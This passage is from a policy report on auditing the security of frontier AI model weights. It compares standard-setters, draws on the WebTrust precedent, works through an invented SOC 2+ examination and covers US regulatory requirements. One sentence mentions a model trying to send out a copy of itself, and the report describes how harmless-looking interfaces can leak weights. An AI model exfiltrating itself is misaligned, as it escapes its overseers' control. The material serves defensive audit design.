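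The accounting profession wants to help write the criteria. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* quotes a report that urges accountants to help shape the criteria for AI. Accountants know how to word a requirement so that two auditors reach the same answer, and how much evidence each test needs. The AICPA has already used an outside organization's technical content once. Its joint offering with AIUC, which Bramwell reported in October, relies on AIUC's standard for AI agents, much as German auditors rely on the BSI's C5 catalogue. The offering is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

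### WebTrust, the closest precedent

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate showing that the site belongs to the bank. A company called a certification authority issues the certificate and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone who stole that key could impersonate any website by signing a certificate for it, and browsers would accept the certificate until their makers found out about the theft. Like an AI developer with its weights, the authority has to use its most valuable file every day without letting anyone copy it.

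The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart issued the first WebTrust criteria for certification authorities in 2000. CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, now runs the programme and licenses the firms that perform the examinations. The criteria cover a signing key from its creation through storage, backup and use to its destruction. The accountants drew the general criteria from a standard the financial industry had written for certificates, and later added criteria based on the rules of the CA/Browser Forum.

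The CA/Browser Forum is a group of certification authorities and browser makers that has met since 2005. Its Baseline Requirements for web certificates are far more specific than the trust services criteria. An authority must keep its signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware that meets a stated standard, and at least two trusted people must take part in backing up or restoring a key. When the authority creates a new root key, the one that all its other keys depend on, staff follow a written script. An auditor watches the procedure or a video of it, then reports on whether staff followed the script.

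The forum revises these rules by vote, often several times a year. A change needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the authorities and more than half of those cast by the browser makers, so neither side can pass one alone. In 2025, the members approved an Apple proposal to cut the maximum life of a web certificate in stages to 47 days by 2029. CPA Canada then updates WebTrust to match, and each edition of the criteria is based on a stated version of the forum's rules.

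Certification authorities pay for all this because Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla require the reports. Each company keeps a list of the authorities that its software trusts, and an authority stays on the list only if it submits a WebTrust report, or one under a comparable European scheme, every year, with no gaps between the periods covered. An authority removed from the lists can no longer sell certificates that work in ordinary browsers.

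The browser makers also control the scope of the audit. The audit statement has to identify the certificates it covers by their digital fingerprints, and the browser makers can compare that list with the certificates they know about. The authority has to publish the statement within three months of the end of the audit period. The statement gives the auditor's opinion and the scope but not the layout of the vault, so anyone can see whether the authority passed, and the statement doesn't show an attacker how to break in.

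The browser makers also police the auditors. In 2016 Mozilla found that a Chinese certificate authority, WoSign, had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signing method. Mozilla stopped trusting WoSign's new certificates and refused to accept further audits by EY's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign.

Even so, an authority can pass its audits and be badly protected. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar, which had passed audits under the European scheme, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT found that a single user name and password gave access to all of DigiNotar's certificate servers. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The forum adopted separate rules on network security the following year, and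 these later became part of WebTrust.

### How far WebTrust carries over to weights

Much of the method used to audit root keys would transfer to model weights. The rule that two people must handle a key backup closely resembles the rule that two people must approve a copy of the weights. Auditors watch the creation of a root key, and they could also watch staff move a finished model from the training cluster to protected storage and check that the leftover copies were deleted. A developer could also publish the auditor's opinion, with fingerprints of the models it covers, and keep the description of its defences private.

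The comparison with WebTrust starts to weaken on the technology. A signing key takes up a few kilobytes at most, and the hardware that stores it can also do the signing, so the key never has to leave. A frontier model takes up terabytes and has to run across many chips at once. The nearest equivalent for weights is confidential computing, which could not resist physical attacks when RAND wrote its report. Auditors of weights cannot yet rely on government-validated hardware for the hardest part of the problem, as WebTrust's auditors can.

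The scope is also harder to check for model weights than for certificates. Browser makers can find a certificate that an authority left off its list, because websites present their certificates to every visitor and most authorities enter them in public logs. Outsiders cannot see an extra copy of a model on a research server. Publishing fingerprints would at best show which models the auditor examined, and readers would still depend on the auditor to find the copies.

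Browser makers can stop trusting a stolen signing key within days, which makes it useless to the thief, but nobody can do this to a stolen model. The people who run an audit scheme for certificates can therefore tolerate an occasional breach like DigiNotar's and learn from it. Criteria for weights would have to prevent some failures that nobody has seen yet, which is a reason to make them stricter than past incidents alone would justify.

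The biggest difference is who demands the report. Four browser makers can make a certification authority's business worthless, so they get the rules they want, and the authorities pay to meet those rules. Frontier developers face no such group. Large customers could ask for a report on weights, but few have much reason to, because their own data may be safe even if the weights aren't. Governments and the cloud companies that host other developers' models have stronger reasons. If whoever writes the weight criteria wanted a balance like the CA/Browser Forum's, they would need to give both groups a vote.

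### Comparing the candidates

The table sets the candidates against the five needs. The ratings are judgements, and the entries for expertise concern weight theft in particular.

| Candidate | Security expertise | Public drafting | Independence from developers | Means to update | Handling of sensitive details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICPA's committee | Strong on auditing, thin on weight theft | Yes, with comment periods | Fairly good, though members' firms sell the examinations | Full revisions about ten years apart, faster on narrow topics | Publishes its criteria in full |
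| NIST and its AI center | Strong, with access to other agencies | Yes | Good commercially, exposed to politics | Permanent staff, but late with its AI overlays | Can work with classified material |
| RAND | Strong | Expert review, no open comment stage | Good | No schedule for revisions | Has staff with security clearances |
| SL5 Task Force | Very strong for SL5 | Public draft | Separate from the developers, but needs their engineers' help | Plans further versions | Leaves key numbers open |
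| CSA | Good on cloud security | Yes | Mixed, since developers are partners in its AI work | Regular, most recently June 2026 | Publishes its criteria in full |
| Frontier Model Forum | Strong, through members' own staff | Publishes finished papers | None | Could be quick | Members share threat information privately |
| A developer | Knows its own system best | None needed | None | Immediate | Keeps everything in-house |

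NIST comes closest to meeting all five needs. It drafts in public, sells nothing to AI developers, and wrote the catalogue that security auditors know best. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, so its staff know something about how these companies work. (The center's name may change, because Katten's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) and other notices show agencies replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) NIST is behind schedule with its overlays for AI, but it can work quickly under orders. In the summer of 2025, after an executive order on cybersecurity, it added controls on software updates to SP 800-53 with a comment period of about two weeks.

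NIST would have trouble winning trust, especially outside the United States. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had standardized. NIST then advised against using the generator and later removed it from the standard. Writing weight criteria for SL4 and SL5 would require knowing how intelligence services attack, and NIST would naturally get some of that knowledge from the NSA. A European regulator might reasonably ask whether the NSA had held something back.

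RAND and the SL5 Task Force are better placed to supply the content than to run the scheme. RAND has the expertise and independence, and its federally funded research centres already handle classified work. But it published the security levels as research, and maintaining an audit standard means answering auditors' questions and issuing corrections year after year. The task force has gone further than anyone else in writing detailed controls, though only for the top level, and those controls would outlast the group only if a permanent body adopted them.

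The CSA could start soonest, because it already writes a catalogue, sets competence rules for accountants and runs a registry. It also has close ties to the companies that auditors would examine. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its partners when it set up its AI Safety Initiative in 2023. These ties do not disqualify it, since certification authorities vote in the CA/Browser Forum too, but the CSA would need to give a comparable say to people whom a theft would harm. Its matrix would also need to specify an attacker and include some numbers.

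The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members know more about protecting frontier weights than almost anyone, and they have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. If the forum wrote the criteria, it would resemble a CA/Browser Forum without the browser makers, because the companies being examined would set the rules without the parties that rely on the results. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have mixed interests because they also rent computers to other developers, but no member has a strong reason to propose a rule that would burden its own research teams. The forum would be more useful as a source of technical comments on someone else's draft.

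A developer that wrote its own criteria could have them ready in a few months. Service providers did something similar under an older kind of report called SAS 70. Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* describes how the AICPA created SAS 70 in 1992 for controls that affect customers' financial statements. SAS 70 had no set criteria, so each provider chose the controls and the auditor looked only at those. Companies came to advertise themselves as "SAS 70 certified" as if they had passed a security standard, and the research firm Gartner called the practice "deceptive and harmful". The trust services criteria were part of the AICPA's response.

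A developer that wrote its own criteria for weight security would be biased, however good its intentions, because it would know which requirements it already met. It could reduce the bias by publishing a draft, inviting outside criticism and explaining each place where the draft fell short of RAND's measures. An accounting firm that helped write the criteria should leave the examination to another firm to avoid judging its own work. With these safeguards, a developer's criteria could serve as a pilot, and the permanent author could learn from the first auditor which requirements were hard to test.

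The CSA could plausibly publish SL3 criteria within about a year, basing them on RAND's measures, with the AICPA or a group of accounting firms advising on the tests. NIST is the better choice for SL4 and above, because those criteria depend on knowledge that governments hold and rarely share.

### Keeping useful details from attackers

Attackers can also read published security criteria. A criminal group that read a set of SL3 criteria would know the minimum defenses to expect at every developer with a clean report. It could also look for gaps in the criteria, and the same gap might exist at several companies.

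Many measures still work when the attacker knows about them. A thief who knows of a limit of 1 percent a year on data leaving an enclave learns mainly that the network is a slow way to steal the model. With two-person approval, the thief still has to corrupt two people. Other measures, such as decoy files and alarm thresholds, lose much of their value once they are known. Whoever writes the criteria can sort requirements by asking whether each would still work against someone who had read it.

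The author could then publish a core and keep an annex for the rest. The core would contain the requirements, the numbers that are safe to disclose, and the definitions, such as what counts as a copy. The annex might hold:

- the attack methods that the outside testing team has to try;
- alarm thresholds and rules for placing decoys;
- known weaknesses in particular chips, network cards and encryption devices;
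- any material that a government supplied on condition of secrecy.

Laboratories that test the chips in bank cards and passports already use public criteria, known as the Common Criteria, and a public method for scoring how difficult an attack is. They share a detailed catalogue of attack methods only with the certifying agencies and some manufacturers, and these groups revise it as techniques improve. This lets the laboratories test against current attacks while the public can still read what a product had to withstand.

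A weights scheme could borrow this arrangement, but an auditor has to restrict any report whose criteria only some readers can see. The developer would therefore probably need two reports or two separate opinions, one on the core for ordinary SOC 2 readers and one on the annex for people who hold it. A developer might pass the core and fail the annex, and customers who saw only the first opinion would not know. Whoever writes the criteria could prevent this by requiring in the core that management disclose whether an auditor had examined the developer against the annex, and whether that opinion was qualified.

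The alternative is to restrict both the criteria and the report to named readers, such as a government agency, the cloud company that hosts the weights, and an insurer. This is simpler, since there is one set of criteria and one report, and it lets the author be frank about weaknesses. It suits a government that wants to know whether a particular developer is safe enough for military work. However, outsiders could not point out lenient requirements, and over time a few readers who all dealt with the same developer might stop objecting. Auditors would also not presume that criteria drafted entirely in private are suitable.

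A public core with a small annex is the better default for SL3, where the annex might be only a few pages long because criminals' methods are fairly well known. At SL4 and SL5 the annex would be longer, and some of it might be classified. Accounting firms that work for the US government employ people with security clearances, so an examination would still be possible. But British or European customers would then have to trust an American auditor's judgment on criteria that their own experts could not read.

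## A worked examination at Security Level 3

Northmere is a fictional AI developer, and all the figures about it are invented. It has one frontier model with 2 TB of weights, and it wants a Type 2 SOC 2+ report covering them for calendar year 2027. No outside body has published SL3 criteria for auditors, so Northmere writes its own, despite the risk of bias.

### Agreeing the criteria and finding the weights

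In September 2026 Northmere's security team picks twelve measures from RAND's SL3 list and rewrites them as criteria. They concern who can reach the weights, where the copies are and who approves changes. They leave out measures such as supplier security, staff training and decoys. RAND adds about 40 measures at SL3 to those of the two lower levels, so a real set would need several times as many criteria. Northmere therefore calls its twelve "selected weight-protection criteria", not "SL3", and publishes a list of the measures it omitted, with reasons.

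The accounting firm has to decide whether the criteria are suitable before it accepts the work. It sends back a draft that limits access to "essential staff" because another auditor might interpret that phrase differently, and Northmere replaces it with RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people. The firm and Northmere use the existing trust services criteria, since the AICPA's proposed revision would not yet be mandatory.

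The next job is to find the weights. Northmere lists nine sets in three places: a training cluster and a research cluster in its own buildings, and a group of machines at a cloud provider, used to serve customers. The list may well be incomplete, because developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk posted by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI.

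Northmere searches its network for weights in November and compares the results with its records of training jobs. It finds fourteen sets, five of them extra. Four of these are versions saved midway through training, on a research file server. The fifth is a 500 GB compressed version on a researcher's workstation, although RAND bars weights from local devices even at SL2. Northmere deletes all five before 1 January. If it had waited until February to search, it would have started the year in breach of its own storage criterion.

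### Writing the description and the assertion

Management's description names the three sites, the nine sets of weights, the software that staff use to access the weights, and how many people have each kind of access. Real reports also cover changes over time. The contents list of Prog Leasing (2026), a Type 2 report on a lease-to-own company, has headings for changes to the system and for incidents since the last review. Northmere has no previous review, but it adopts both headings so that next year's readers can see whether, for example, it has opened a fourth site.

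The cloud provider's site is harder to cover, because Northmere does not control the doors there. SOC 2 allows two ways of handling such a supplier. Under the carve-out method, the description leaves out the supplier's controls and readers turn to the supplier's own SOC 2 report. Under the inclusive method, the description includes those controls, the supplier signs its own assertion and the auditor tests them. The provider's own report probably does not cover whether every public route to the machines passes two locked doors, so Northmere negotiates the inclusive method for physical security. A large provider could easily refuse, in which case the door criterion would cover only two of the three sites and Northmere would have to state this plainly in the description.

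At the end of the year, Northmere's management signs the assertion, which covers the trust services criteria for security and the twelve added criteria. Management needs its own grounds for signing, so the security team has run internal checks every quarter.

### The control matrix

The control matrix links each criterion to a control and a test. The shortened version below gives the number of items the auditor could test for each criterion and marks the tests that also serve the standard criteria.

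| Added criterion | Items in 2027 | Main test | Standard criterion also served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights exist only in listed central locations | 3 locations | Search the network for other copies | CC6.1, in part |
| 2. Machines that hold weights or their keys do nothing else | 5,200 machines | Compare every machine's settings and job records | None |
| 3. Two people, one of them the security chief, approve each copy | 18 copies | Inspect all 18, starting from storage logs | CC6.1, CC6.7 |
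| 4. Two people other than the requester approve each grant of access | 640 approvals | Inspect a sample, or all by script | CC6.2, CC6.3 |
| 5. At most 100 people run their own code on the weights, 50 work with them directly and 20 copy them | 365 daily account lists | Count the accounts | CC6.3, in part |
| 6. Staff reach the weights only through reviewed interfaces | 4 interfaces | Specialists read the code and try to extract weights | None |
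| 7. Every public route has two locked doors or staffed checkpoints | 3 sites | Walk the routes | CC6.4 |
| 8. Guards sweep each site for unauthorized devices monthly | 36 sweeps | Inspect the records and watch one sweep | None |
| 9. Nobody can edit the access log, and staff review alerts within a working day | 4,100 alerts | Try to edit the log; sample the alerts | CC7.2 |
| 10. Staff install critical updates within two days on personal devices and seven on production systems | 61 updates | Compare release and installation dates by script | CC8.1 |
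| 11. Two people approve each change to listed sensitive code | 2,300 changes | Compare authors and approvers by script | CC8.1 |
| 12. A skilled outside team attacks the system yearly, and Northmere fixes what it finds | 1 exercise | Read the contract, the full report and the repair records | CC4.1, in part |

A test that serves both sets of criteria must check each grant of access against two requirements. CC6.3 requires, roughly, that someone with the authority approved the grant and that it suited the person's job. Criterion 4 requires approval by two people other than the requester. A grant with one genuine approval could therefore satisfy CC6.3 and fail Criterion 4.

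### Bringing in security specialists

An accountant can count approvers and inspect doors, but testing criterion 6 requires an engineer. RAND suggests that the customer interface should accept only text and return only the model's output. Researchers who train the model further could have two more functions, one that runs data forward through the model and returns the result from its last layer, and one that sends corrections back through the layers. None of these functions returns the weights directly.

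Other functions that look harmless can leak all the weights. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight by its position, which a thief can run repeatedly to copy the whole file. An engineer can also extract the weights through code that lets users measure the model's errors in any way they choose. A reviewer who only checked that the security chief had signed a form for each interface would miss both problems. Northmere's auditor therefore hires two independent engineers for six weeks to read the code behind all four interfaces and try to extract the weights of a small dummy model.

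The AICPA's attestation standards allow a firm to use outside specialists under certain conditions. The partner in charge has to be satisfied that the staff and specialists together have the necessary skills. The firm has to check each specialist's competence and objectivity and agree with them on the scope of their work. It also has to understand their field well enough to judge whether their findings are reasonable and fit the other evidence. The firm remains solely responsible for the opinion, and a clean opinion does not mention the specialists.

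The objectivity rule will be hard to satisfy for weights. Many of the engineers who know how to extract a model's weights work for AI developers or own shares in them. A rival's engineer would be well qualified, but Northmere would reasonably refuse to show that person its code.

### Testing 640 approvals

During 2027 Northmere grants access to the weights 640 times. The auditor checks a random sample of 25 grants, finds that two authorized people approved each one, and records no exceptions. This is weak evidence that all 640 grants were properly approved, because a sample of 25 would probably miss a handful of exceptions.

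Let *p* be the true share of grants that broke the rule. The chance that a randomly chosen grant is sound is 1 − *p*. If the population is large, so that drawing one grant hardly changes the odds for the next, the chance that all *n* grants in a sample are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, the auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

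(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

With *n* = 25, taking the 25th root of both sides gives 1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.887, so *p* is about 11.3%. The clean sample therefore rules out failure rates above 11.3% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower rates. At a rate of 11%, about 70 of the 640 grants would be improper.

To rule out a failure rate of 1%, the auditor fixes *p* and solves for *n* by taking logarithms:

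*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor therefore needs to check 299 grants and find all of them sound. The formula overstates the number needed because it assumes a population much larger than 640. An exact calculation for 640 grants shows that checking about 222 would be enough to rule out seven or more bad ones (just over 1%). That is still about a third of the year's grants.

A possible failure rate of 11% is too high for a control over weights, though it may be tolerable for one over expense claims, because a single improper grant of access to weights could let a thief in. Northmere's approval tool stores each request as a structured record, so a short script can compare the requester with the approvers for all 640 requests. This is quicker than inspecting a sample of 299 by hand, and it removes the sampling error.

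Checking all 640 records still has two weaknesses. The records omit any access that bypassed the tool, so the auditor should work from the storage system's own log, as with copies of the weights. The script also cannot detect whether an approver thought about the request. The random sample of 25 helps with this because a person can read each request and check whether the stated reason matched the project. If an approver regularly approved requests four seconds after they arrived, the auditor should ask why.

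### When one approval fails

Suppose instead that one of the 25 grants fails because the researcher who requested access on 14 May was also one of the two approvers. Mondaq's *The evolution of SOC reporting*, which summarizes a 2024 benchmark study, lists related failures among the common exceptions in user access reviews, including reviewers who checked their own access and reviews that staff never performed or never documented.

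In Northmere's report the result would appear like this:

| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two people other than the requester approve each grant of access | Inspected a random sample of 25 of the 640 grants | Exception: in 1 of the 25, the requester was one of the two approvers |
| Access ends after 30 days unless two people renew it | Compared the end dates for the same 25 grants with the access log | No exceptions noted |
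| The approval tool rejects a requester's own approval | Watched an administrator try to approve his own test request on 9 December | No exceptions noted |

With one failure in 25, the true failure rate could be as high as about 18% at the same confidence, which would be more than 110 of the 640 grants. The auditor has to find out why the failure happened before deciding how much it matters, and the obvious next step is to check all 640 grants with a script.

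If the script finds no other cases, the failure rate is 1 in 640. The researcher had a second account for two days while covering for an absent manager, and the tool compared account names, not people. Her access was to an interface that returned only text, and the logs show no unusual use. The auditor would probably leave the exception in the table, give a clean opinion, and expect Northmere to close the loophole.

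Suppose that the script finds 22 more, all made between 3 March and 17 June, because a software update had switched off the rule against self-approval. Three of the 23 grants allowed people to copy the weights. For fifteen weeks the control did not work as management claimed, so the auditor should qualify the opinion on the added criteria. The opinion on the trust services criteria might still be clean, since a second, authorized person had approved each of the 23 grants. A random sample of 25 grants would have missed all of them about four times in ten.

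Small breaches of a numerical limit are harder to judge. If 103 people could run code on the weights for six days in August, Northmere broke its limit of 100. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the test for the standard criteria is whether the controls materially meet each criterion. By that test, three extra people for six days would be only an exception. The limit is itself a judgement on which RAND's experts disagreed, so a small overshoot is weak evidence of danger. An overshoot of 60 people for half a year would be material under any interpretation.

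An auditor who found serious failures across most of the twelve criteria would give an adverse opinion, meaning that the controls did not meet the criteria. If Northmere refused access to the evidence, for example by forbidding the network search, the auditor would have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

### What the red team's results can prove

In September Northmere pays an outside team of six people to attack the system for ten weeks. As RAND recommends, Northmere gives the team the system's design and code, and ordinary staff accounts. Criterion 12 requires Northmere to hold the exercise and repair the flaws the team finds, and the auditor checks both. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly has auditors check that red-team findings about hostile prompts led to better controls.

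The team's work is also evidence about the other controls, though successful and blocked attacks count differently. If the team reads out weights one at a time through a forgotten debugging tool, criterion 6 was not met for as long as the tool was there, possibly since January. The auditor has to count this failure even though Northmere repaired the tool in October. If the team tries to copy a dummy file without approval and the system refuses, that is evidence that criterion 3 was met, but only on the day of the attempt. The auditor still has to test the 18 real copies made during the year.

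A failed attack by the red team does not show that SL3 attackers would also fail, especially as Northmere's team was smaller than RAND's ceiling of ten people and had a deadline. Criterion 12 requires only that Northmere hire the team and repair the faults, so a company could lose a complete copy of its weights to the red team and still meet the criterion. Northmere agrees to state in its description how far the team got, which will interest readers more than whether the exercise took place.

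Northmere chose and paid the team, so the auditor should read the full report rather than management's summary and speak to the team without management in the room. If the contract excluded the cloud site or social engineering (tricking staff into helping), the results provide no evidence about either.

### Wording the opinion

The auditor signs in March 2028. An ordinary opinion, such as the one in Discourse's *CDCK 2026 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026) on a maker of forum software, judges the controls against the company's service commitments. Northmere has made no commitment to customers about the theft of its weights, so that wording cannot carry the added criteria. They get a separate paragraph. After the failure of the approval tool it might read:

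> From 3 March to 17 June 2027, the tool that controls access to the model weights accepted a requester's own approval as one of the two required. Of the 640 grants of access during the year, 23 relied on such an approval. The controls therefore did not meet added criterion 4 during that period. In our opinion, except for the matter described above, the controls stated in the description operated effectively, in all material respects, throughout the period 1 January to 31 December 2027 to meet the twelve added criteria listed in the description.

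Neither "SL3" nor "certified" appears.

The opinion also needs the usual paragraph on limitations. The auditor of CoGrader, a maker of grading software, warns that controls may not always operate effectively and may become inadequate as conditions change. Northmere's auditor should add more specific limitations, for instance that the opinion is not a prediction of whether any particular attacker would succeed and does not cover models trained after 31 December.

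The work has taken eighteen months from the first draft of the criteria. No developer is known to have bought such an examination, so its price is unknown. Ordinary SOC 2 fees would be a poor guide, since they don't cover engineers who can attack an AI system. The standard part is also long. The Type 2 report on ANS (2025), a British cloud company, has more than 120 pages on the controls and tests for the security category alone.

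### How such an examination goes wrong

Northmere could have got a clean report by choosing easier criteria. Suppose 130 people could run their own code on the weights when Northmere started drafting the criteria. It could have set the limit at 150, left the limit out, or defined "run code" so narrowly that 40 of them no longer counted. The auditor is supposed to reject biased or incomplete criteria, but the developer pays the auditor and could look for a more accommodating firm. The list of omitted measures is the best protection, because readers can compare it with RAND's measures and ask about the gaps.

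An auditor without the right expertise could miss failures even with good criteria. For criterion 1, it might ask the head of infrastructure where the weights are and record nine sets, when a search would have found fourteen. Auditors call this inquiry, the weakest kind of evidence. Clients should check a firm's qualifications, experience and peer review results before hiring it, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. In a peer review, another accounting firm inspects a sample of the firm's work. Anyone can look up a firm's status in an AICPA database, according to Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026). A good result shows that the firm follows the standards in its ordinary work, but is unlikely to show whether it can recognize an interface that leaks weights.

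The February 2026 *Journal of Accountancy* article mainly warned about look-alike reports. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 examinations, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms, so they refer clients to networks of firms that sign the reports. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, said there were signs that "fast and easy" might reduce quality and objectivity. Terry O'Brien, another member, described reports that were identical except for the client's logo. Both work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have an interest in the complaint. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. The article does credit the tools with sparing clients dozens of screenshots, and a script that reads all 640 of Northmere's approvals is the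 same kind of tool.

In April, *SOC engagements* in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy warned that contracts with tool providers threaten an auditor's independence if they limit the auditor's ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. The warning also applies to examinations of model weights, where a developer might demand similar limits on security grounds.

AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026), announced to peer reviewers in May, lists the number of hours spent on a SOC 2 engagement as a risk factor. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the alert tells reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. When a firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may pull about five engagements led by different partners and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's. If the risk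 assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not respond to each client's risks, the work is "nonconforming", meaning it did not follow professional standards in all material respects. The firm may then have to revise its quality system or let an outsider review finished engagements. From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews of firms with SOC 2 clients.

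Peer reviewers would need to apply this carefully to weight security. If a second developer hired Northmere's auditor, the two reports should use the same criteria so that readers could compare them. The tests should differ, because one developer might keep its weights in its own buildings and the other might rent all its infrastructure. The sample sizes could still be the same, because (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 does not depend on the size of the population. They should depend on the failure rate that readers can tolerate. A firm that tests 25 changes to a company's marketing website and 25 grants of access to its model weights has probably not considered what that rate should be for each.

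## What the report could be relied on for, and what else could do the job

Northmere's auditor signs the report in March 2028, and someone then has to decide what it can be used for. By that date, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and six companies will have been under a similar but voluntary commitment to the White House for eighteen months. Neither is mainly about model weights. The verdicts in this table are judgements.

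| Who asks | What they ask for | Would a SOC 2+ report on weights meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Outside assessment of the controls on frontier models | In part: the form fits, but most of the subject does not |
| Illinois, from 2028 | A yearly audit of the developer's safety framework and disclosures | In part: evidence on one of ten framework subjects |
| California, from 2029 | Registration of firms that audit certain AI controls | The law accepts the report format but sets no security requirement to meet |
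| EU code of practice | Outside review of security measures, among other checks | In part, and more so if the criteria follow the code |
| Large customers | A SOC 2 report on the product they buy | In full, though few of them ask about weights |
| Insurers | Evidence of how likely and how large a loss would be | In part: evidence on controls, none on likelihood |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, about a page of commitments. The companies promised internal controls on their frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,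 2026).

The outside assessor's job is to determine whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An assessor can answer that kind of question with a Type 2 examination, and the board committee could read the full report.

The report's subject fits the commitments less well. The promised controls monitor what models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into other systems. None of the four commitments mentions the theft of weights. A few controls would serve both purposes. For example, a hardware limit on outgoing data would slow both a thief and a model trying to send out a copy of itself. But Northmere's report contains nothing on whether its model could help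 someone make a chemical weapon, so the report would cover only a small part of what the signatories promised.

The signatories also left open how the assessment should work. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could in principle include criteria for weights. However, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. These concerns are another reason to have an outside body write the criteria.

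### Who counts as an independent assessor

Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, argued in November that the accord has a serious gap. The signatories did not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) concludes that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, reviews controls it helped to design, and issues a favourable report.

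Schellman sells the kind of assessment she recommends, as a note above the article discloses. Her remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors and independent quality reviews. Accounting firms already have both, so such rules would favour Schellman over a small group of security researchers. Still, anyone can read the accord and see that the definitions are missing, as she says. She also concedes that experience in assurance alone does not qualify a firm to assess every aspect of an AI system.

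A SOC 2+ examination would close some of the gap, because only a licensed accounting firm can sign the opinion, the AICPA's independence rules apply, and other firms inspect the firm's work. But a developer can still choose a narrow system and easy criteria, so two signatories could both hold clean SOC 2+ reports and have very different levels of protection. Published criteria would fix this problem in a way that better rules on who may be an auditor would not.

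### Illinois's annual audits

The most demanding of the new laws is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the framework rules and some related disclosure duties.

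The framework has to cover ten subjects. The seventh is cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The others include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, responses to safety incidents and risks from the developer's own use of its models. A SOC 2+ report on weights would give the Illinois auditor good evidence on the seventh subject and almost none on the other nine.

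Even on weights, the overlap is uncertain because the act does not define "unreleased". The word might mean any weights that the developer has not published, including those of a model that customers can query but not download. Or it might mean only the weights of models that have not launched, in which case Northmere's cloud site, where its commercial model runs, would fall outside the audit.

The act sets no level of security either. The auditor checks whether the developer did what its own framework describes. If Northmere put its twelve criteria into that framework, it would be legally required to follow them. But the act forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith, so a cautious lawyer might advise Northmere to promise "appropriate access controls" instead of a 20-person limit on who can copy the weights.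 Legislators could remove this incentive to be vague by requiring frameworks to include specific numbers.

An ordinary SOC 2+ report would also need changes before Illinois could accept it:

- The Illinois report lists the people who worked on the audit and carries the lead auditor's signature, whereas an accounting firm normally signs in the firm's name.
- It explains each material deviation and gives any recommendations for improvement. A service auditor reports exceptions and usually leaves advice out.
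- The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it, which an auditor would have to allow for when restricting the report's use.
- The auditor follows "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants use that phrase for audits of financial statements, while SOC 2 examinations come under the attestation standards. The legislature probably did not mean to exclude them, but official guidance would help.

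The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to review material on the developer's premises. These limits make sense because the auditor's files would help someone steal the weights, but they could also leave the auditor without enough documentation to support its opinion. To avoid this, the auditor could record what it inspected and found without keeping copies of the network diagrams or access lists.

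The audit matters partly because other disclosures may leave out a theft. In Illinois, stealing weights counts as a critical safety incident by itself only if it results in death or injury. Under that definition, a spy who copied a model and did nothing visible with it would not trigger a report to the state.

### California's register of auditors

California has regulated AI auditors more than the audits themselves. Under a law enacted in September, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered with the state from 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). These audits examine controls, processes or systems for an AI model that are necessary for compliance with state law.

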